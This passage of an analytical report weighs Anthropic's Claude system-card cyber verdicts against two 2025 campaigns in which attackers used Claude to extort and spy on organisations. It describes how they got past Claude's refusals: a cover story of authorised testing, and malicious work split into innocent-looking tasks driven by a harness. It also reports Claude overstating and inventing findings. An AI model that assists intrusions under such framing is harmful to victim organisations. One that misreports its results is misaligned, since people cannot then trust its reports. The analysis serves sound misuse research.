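Vetting also favours large organisations. Anthropic had counted small and medium-sized firms among the likely victims it worried about in 2025, yet in June only about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The October programme opened access to more of them, but a small firm with no security staff is unlikely to apply. Such a firm will benefit mainly by installing updates after its software suppliers fix their products.

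## Did real attacks bear out the cards' verdicts?

Neither of the two large hacking campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 came close to a catastrophe as the company defined one, so its main verdict held up. Its verdict on autonomy held up less well. In late September, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not run mostly autonomous operations, but earlier that month the company had caught a state-sponsored group using Claude, almost certainly an older model, to do most of the work in real intrusions.

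### What the verdicts claimed

In May 2025, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did not demonstrate "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". In September, it said it believed that "current AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5" could not yet "substantially increase the number or scale of cyber-enabled catastrophic events". It added that red teamers had found Sonnet 4.5 unable to run mostly autonomous or advanced operations.

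The claims about catastrophe and autonomy need different evidence, because a model could do most of the work in a hundred thefts without causing a catastrophe. In September, Anthropic also gave no separate verdict on small attacks, although it had listed a dramatic rise in them as one of its three main concerns. The first of the two campaigns resembled these small attacks.

### One criminal, seventeen victims

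Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen files instead of locking the victims out of them, which is the usual ransomware method. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic did not report how many victims paid.

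Claude worked on every stage of the attacks. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped collect passwords inside the networks, disguised malware and sorted the stolen data. It also analyzed the victims' finances to suggest a ransom, then wrote a threatening note for each victim.

The human supplied the goals and a file of standing instructions, which contained preferred methods, priorities for choosing victims, and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic said the file was only a guide and that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to get into a network and what to take.

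Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, made one attack sound more autonomous than the company's later report did. He told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", a remark quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described humans as "very much in the loop" in the same case, and said the attacker had started with remote access that was already compromised. Both descriptions can be true if Claude worked on every stage while a person directed it.

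The instruction file also suggests that the criminal knew a good deal about hacking, so the case is better evidence that Claude can help a skilled criminal do more than that it can make a beginner skilled. The August report includes a more relevant finding about beginners. People with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware, which Anthropic thought would previously have taken years of training.

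### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the second campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on 13 November. It called the attackers GTG-1002 and had high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

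The table summarises Anthropic's account of who did what.

| Stage | Claude | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Very little | Chose the targets and built the software that ran the campaign |
| Scouting | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Found flaws and prepared exploits | Approved the move from scouting to attack |
| Moving through the network | Tested stolen passwords and worked out what they opened | Reviewed the passwords and approved access to especially sensitive systems |
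| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | None reported |

Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post with the same title, it said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time was at most about 14% in either example, but it included the decisions to attack and to steal data.

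The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools. Its own contribution was mainly a framework that connected Claude to the tools, tracked progress and moved the attack from one stage to the next.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check its results carefully, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

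### Which models could the attackers have used?

Anthropic did not name the model in its account of either campaign. It detected GTG-1002 about two weeks before Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September and spent the next ten days investigating and banning accounts, so it had probably finished before the release. On the day of the news, the LessWrong user baybar presumed that the group had used Opus 4.1 but thought Sonnet 4 was possible. Opus 4 was also available by the time of the campaign.

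The criminal in the extortion case probably used a Claude 4 model or an older one, because Anthropic later dated its findings on that case to June 2025, two months before Opus 4.1 came out.

The attacks therefore test the May verdict most directly. They are also relevant to the September verdict, because Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat its predecessors on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests. If an older model could do most of the work in a real intrusion, Sonnet 4.5 very likely could too.

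Anthropic already knew about GTG-1002 when it published the Sonnet 4.5 card, but did not mention the campaign in the card's conclusions on cyber. In a post about the new model, it described espionage against telecommunications infrastructure by an actor resembling a Chinese APT. That was probably a different operation, since Anthropic did not list telecommunications among GTG-1002's targets and had already described another Chinese case in August. The company may have had good reasons to keep GTG-1002 secret while it dealt with victims and the authorities. It could still have warned, without identifying the campaign, that people were achieving more with Claude than the red teamers had.

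### Did Anthropic understate Claude's ability?

baybar argued that it did. A reader of the September card would have thought such an attack was not yet possible, yet an earlier and presumably weaker model had already carried one out. baybar concluded that system cards tend to understate what models can do, and that people will keep discovering a model's abilities for months or even years after its release.

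Anthropic's own wording supports the charge. In September the company reported that Sonnet 4.5 could not conduct "mostly-autonomous" operations, and in November it wrote that attackers had used Claude to carry out intrusions "largely autonomously". Few readers would guess that a campaign in which the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work does not count as "mostly-autonomous".

Another commenter in baybar's thread accepted that Sonnet 4.5 probably couldn't conduct advanced operations but thought this offered little safety, because the tools used in the GTG-1002 campaign are not hard to learn and many targets don't require anything better. The commenter suspected that convincing scam emails, which trick employees into giving away passwords, were an even bigger threat than competent use of these tools. Anthropic's tests were a poor guide to this danger, because a near-zero score on Expert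 challenges matters little when the targets are easy to break into.

One could reply that the main verdict was about catastrophe, and that neither campaign did damage on that scale. If each of the 17 victims of the extortion campaign had lost $10 million, the total would be $170 million, less than a thousandth of the $200 billion or more implied by Anthropic's definition of catastrophe. The damage from GTG-1002, the espionage campaign, is harder to estimate in dollars, but Anthropic reported no deaths or wrecked infrastructure from it.

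This is a good defence of Anthropic's literal claim. But the verdict is very hard to prove wrong, because Claude could have helped with hundreds of such campaigns before the total reached the threshold. A hospital security manager who read that the model lacked "catastrophically risky capabilities" would have learned almost nothing about whether criminals could use it against the hospital.

A second reply is that the red teamers were judging what Sonnet 4.5 could do largely by itself, whereas GTG-1002 had skilled operators and purpose-built software. A third commenter in the thread suggested that Anthropic may have known about the campaign when it wrote the card and decided it did not count as "mostly-autonomous". The commenter still thought the card understated what the model could do.

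The large effect of the Incalmo harness had already shown that the distinction is real. But a state-sponsored group can build such software and has people to supervise it, so the autonomy verdict may have been accurate about the model alone but misleading about what such a group could do with it.

The campaign is weaker evidence of uplift than the 80% to 90% figure suggests. A well-resourced state group might have broken into the same organisations without Claude, though more slowly or with more staff. Nobody outside the group knows how many of the intrusions depended on the model.

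### How far can outsiders trust the account?

Almost all the public evidence about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. The company did not name the victims, state exactly how many intrusions succeeded or show how it calculated Claude's share of the work. Its report contains no technical traces, such as addresses or files used in the attacks, that outside researchers could compare with their own records. Anthropic notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities, but readers can't check what it told them.

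Some security researchers were sceptical. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. His objection is reasonable, since ordinary users also have to deal with Claude's refusals and mistakes. But Anthropic's account doesn't require the attackers to have had unusual control over the model. According to Anthropic, they gave it small tasks and a cover story, got many false results, and succeeded against only a few of about 30 targets, which patient attackers could do with an unreliable tool.

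The 80% to 90% figure is more doubtful. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so its records would not include work the operators did elsewhere. Building the framework must have taken considerable effort, and Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for further operations. Counting this other work would lower Claude's share, perhaps by a lot.

Anthropic also corrected its public summary the next day. The summary first said that Claude made "thousands of requests per second", and Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is hundreds of times slower. The error shows that Anthropic published its most dramatic figure without checking it properly. It doesn't undermine the main finding that Claude was doing much of the work, because several requests a second is still far faster than a person could type.

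### What the tests missed

Anthropic's tests mostly measured Claude working alone, but both campaigns had a person in charge. A person can make a large difference with little work. Suppose an attack has five stages, and Claude completes each one 70% of the time. Alone, it completes all five about 17% of the time. If an operator checks each stage and has Claude retry each failed stage once, the success rate rises to 91% per stage and about 62% for the whole attack, as long as the failures don't alert the victim. Five short checks are close to the amount of human work Anthropic reported for each GTG-1002 campaign.

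A trial with human participants could have measured this, and Anthropic was already running such trials in biology. In one, experts working with Claude Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than with earlier models. Anthropic listed no similar trial among its cyber tests.

The attackers also split their work into tasks that looked innocent separately. Each Claude agent received a routine technical request without the malicious context, and the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic's refusal tests checked whether Claude recognised malicious requests or files, so they were a poor check on an attack whose purpose was visible only across many requests. Splitting the work probably also made Claude more capable, because the models often lost track of long plans, and here the framework kept track of the plan while each agent did a short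 task.

Anthropic's range tests measured success on one network at a time, while GTG-1002 attacked several organisations in parallel. If Claude and its operators had only a 10% chance against each of 30 targets, they would break into three on average and have about a 96% chance of breaking into at least one.

The campaign also provides limited evidence of how attacks using Claude fare against active defenders, which the ranges lacked. GTG-1002 broke into real organisations that Anthropic called high-value targets, but Anthropic did not report how well the victims had defended themselves, or whether defenders had stopped the attacks that failed.

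Anthropic had foreseen much of this. Its May threat models included the possibility that a model would let elite attackers run many more operations at once, "possibly assisted by an expert-distilled harness", which describes GTG-1002 fairly well. The closest tests were the ranges where Claude used the Incalmo harness. When Anthropic dropped Incalmo for Sonnet 4.5, it lost its best measure of what a well-equipped attacker could do with the model.

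### The verdict on Opus 4.5

Anthropic published the Claude Opus 4.5 card later in November, after disclosing GTG-1002. In it, Anthropic wrote that the model "does not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain", almost exactly what it had written about the Claude 4 models in May.

The card mentioned both campaigns. Anthropic acknowledged that attackers of varying skill were beginning to use AI models in real operations, and that it might have to reconsider its tests and protections as models became more autonomous. It also promised to do more to counter cyber threats and to keep publishing reports on models' abilities and on misuse.

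The threat models changed little. Anthropic dropped the labels "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" and cut September's three scenarios back to two, which closely resembled May's. It kept the concern about elite attackers running more operations at once but removed the mention of a harness.

The descriptions of the main tests were also nearly the same as in May. Claude still worked alone, with up to thirty attempts at each challenge. Anthropic added no test with a human operator, a divided task or several simultaneous targets, and its list of evaluations no longer included the ranges. The American and British government institutes tested the model for cyber risks before its release, but the card did not include their findings.

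Anthropic also specified that the harm in a catastrophe had to come from a single incident. The company was "highly uncertain" whether a cyberattack could do that much damage at once, and noted that none had so far. Under this definition, a campaign of 30 separate thefts counts as a catastrophe only if one of the thefts would by itself. The verdict on Opus 4.5 could therefore hold even if there were many more campaigns like GTG-1002.

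In the same card, Anthropic promised protections in proportion to a model's most consequential cyber abilities. By June 2026, it had given Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, because Sonnet 5 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos 5.
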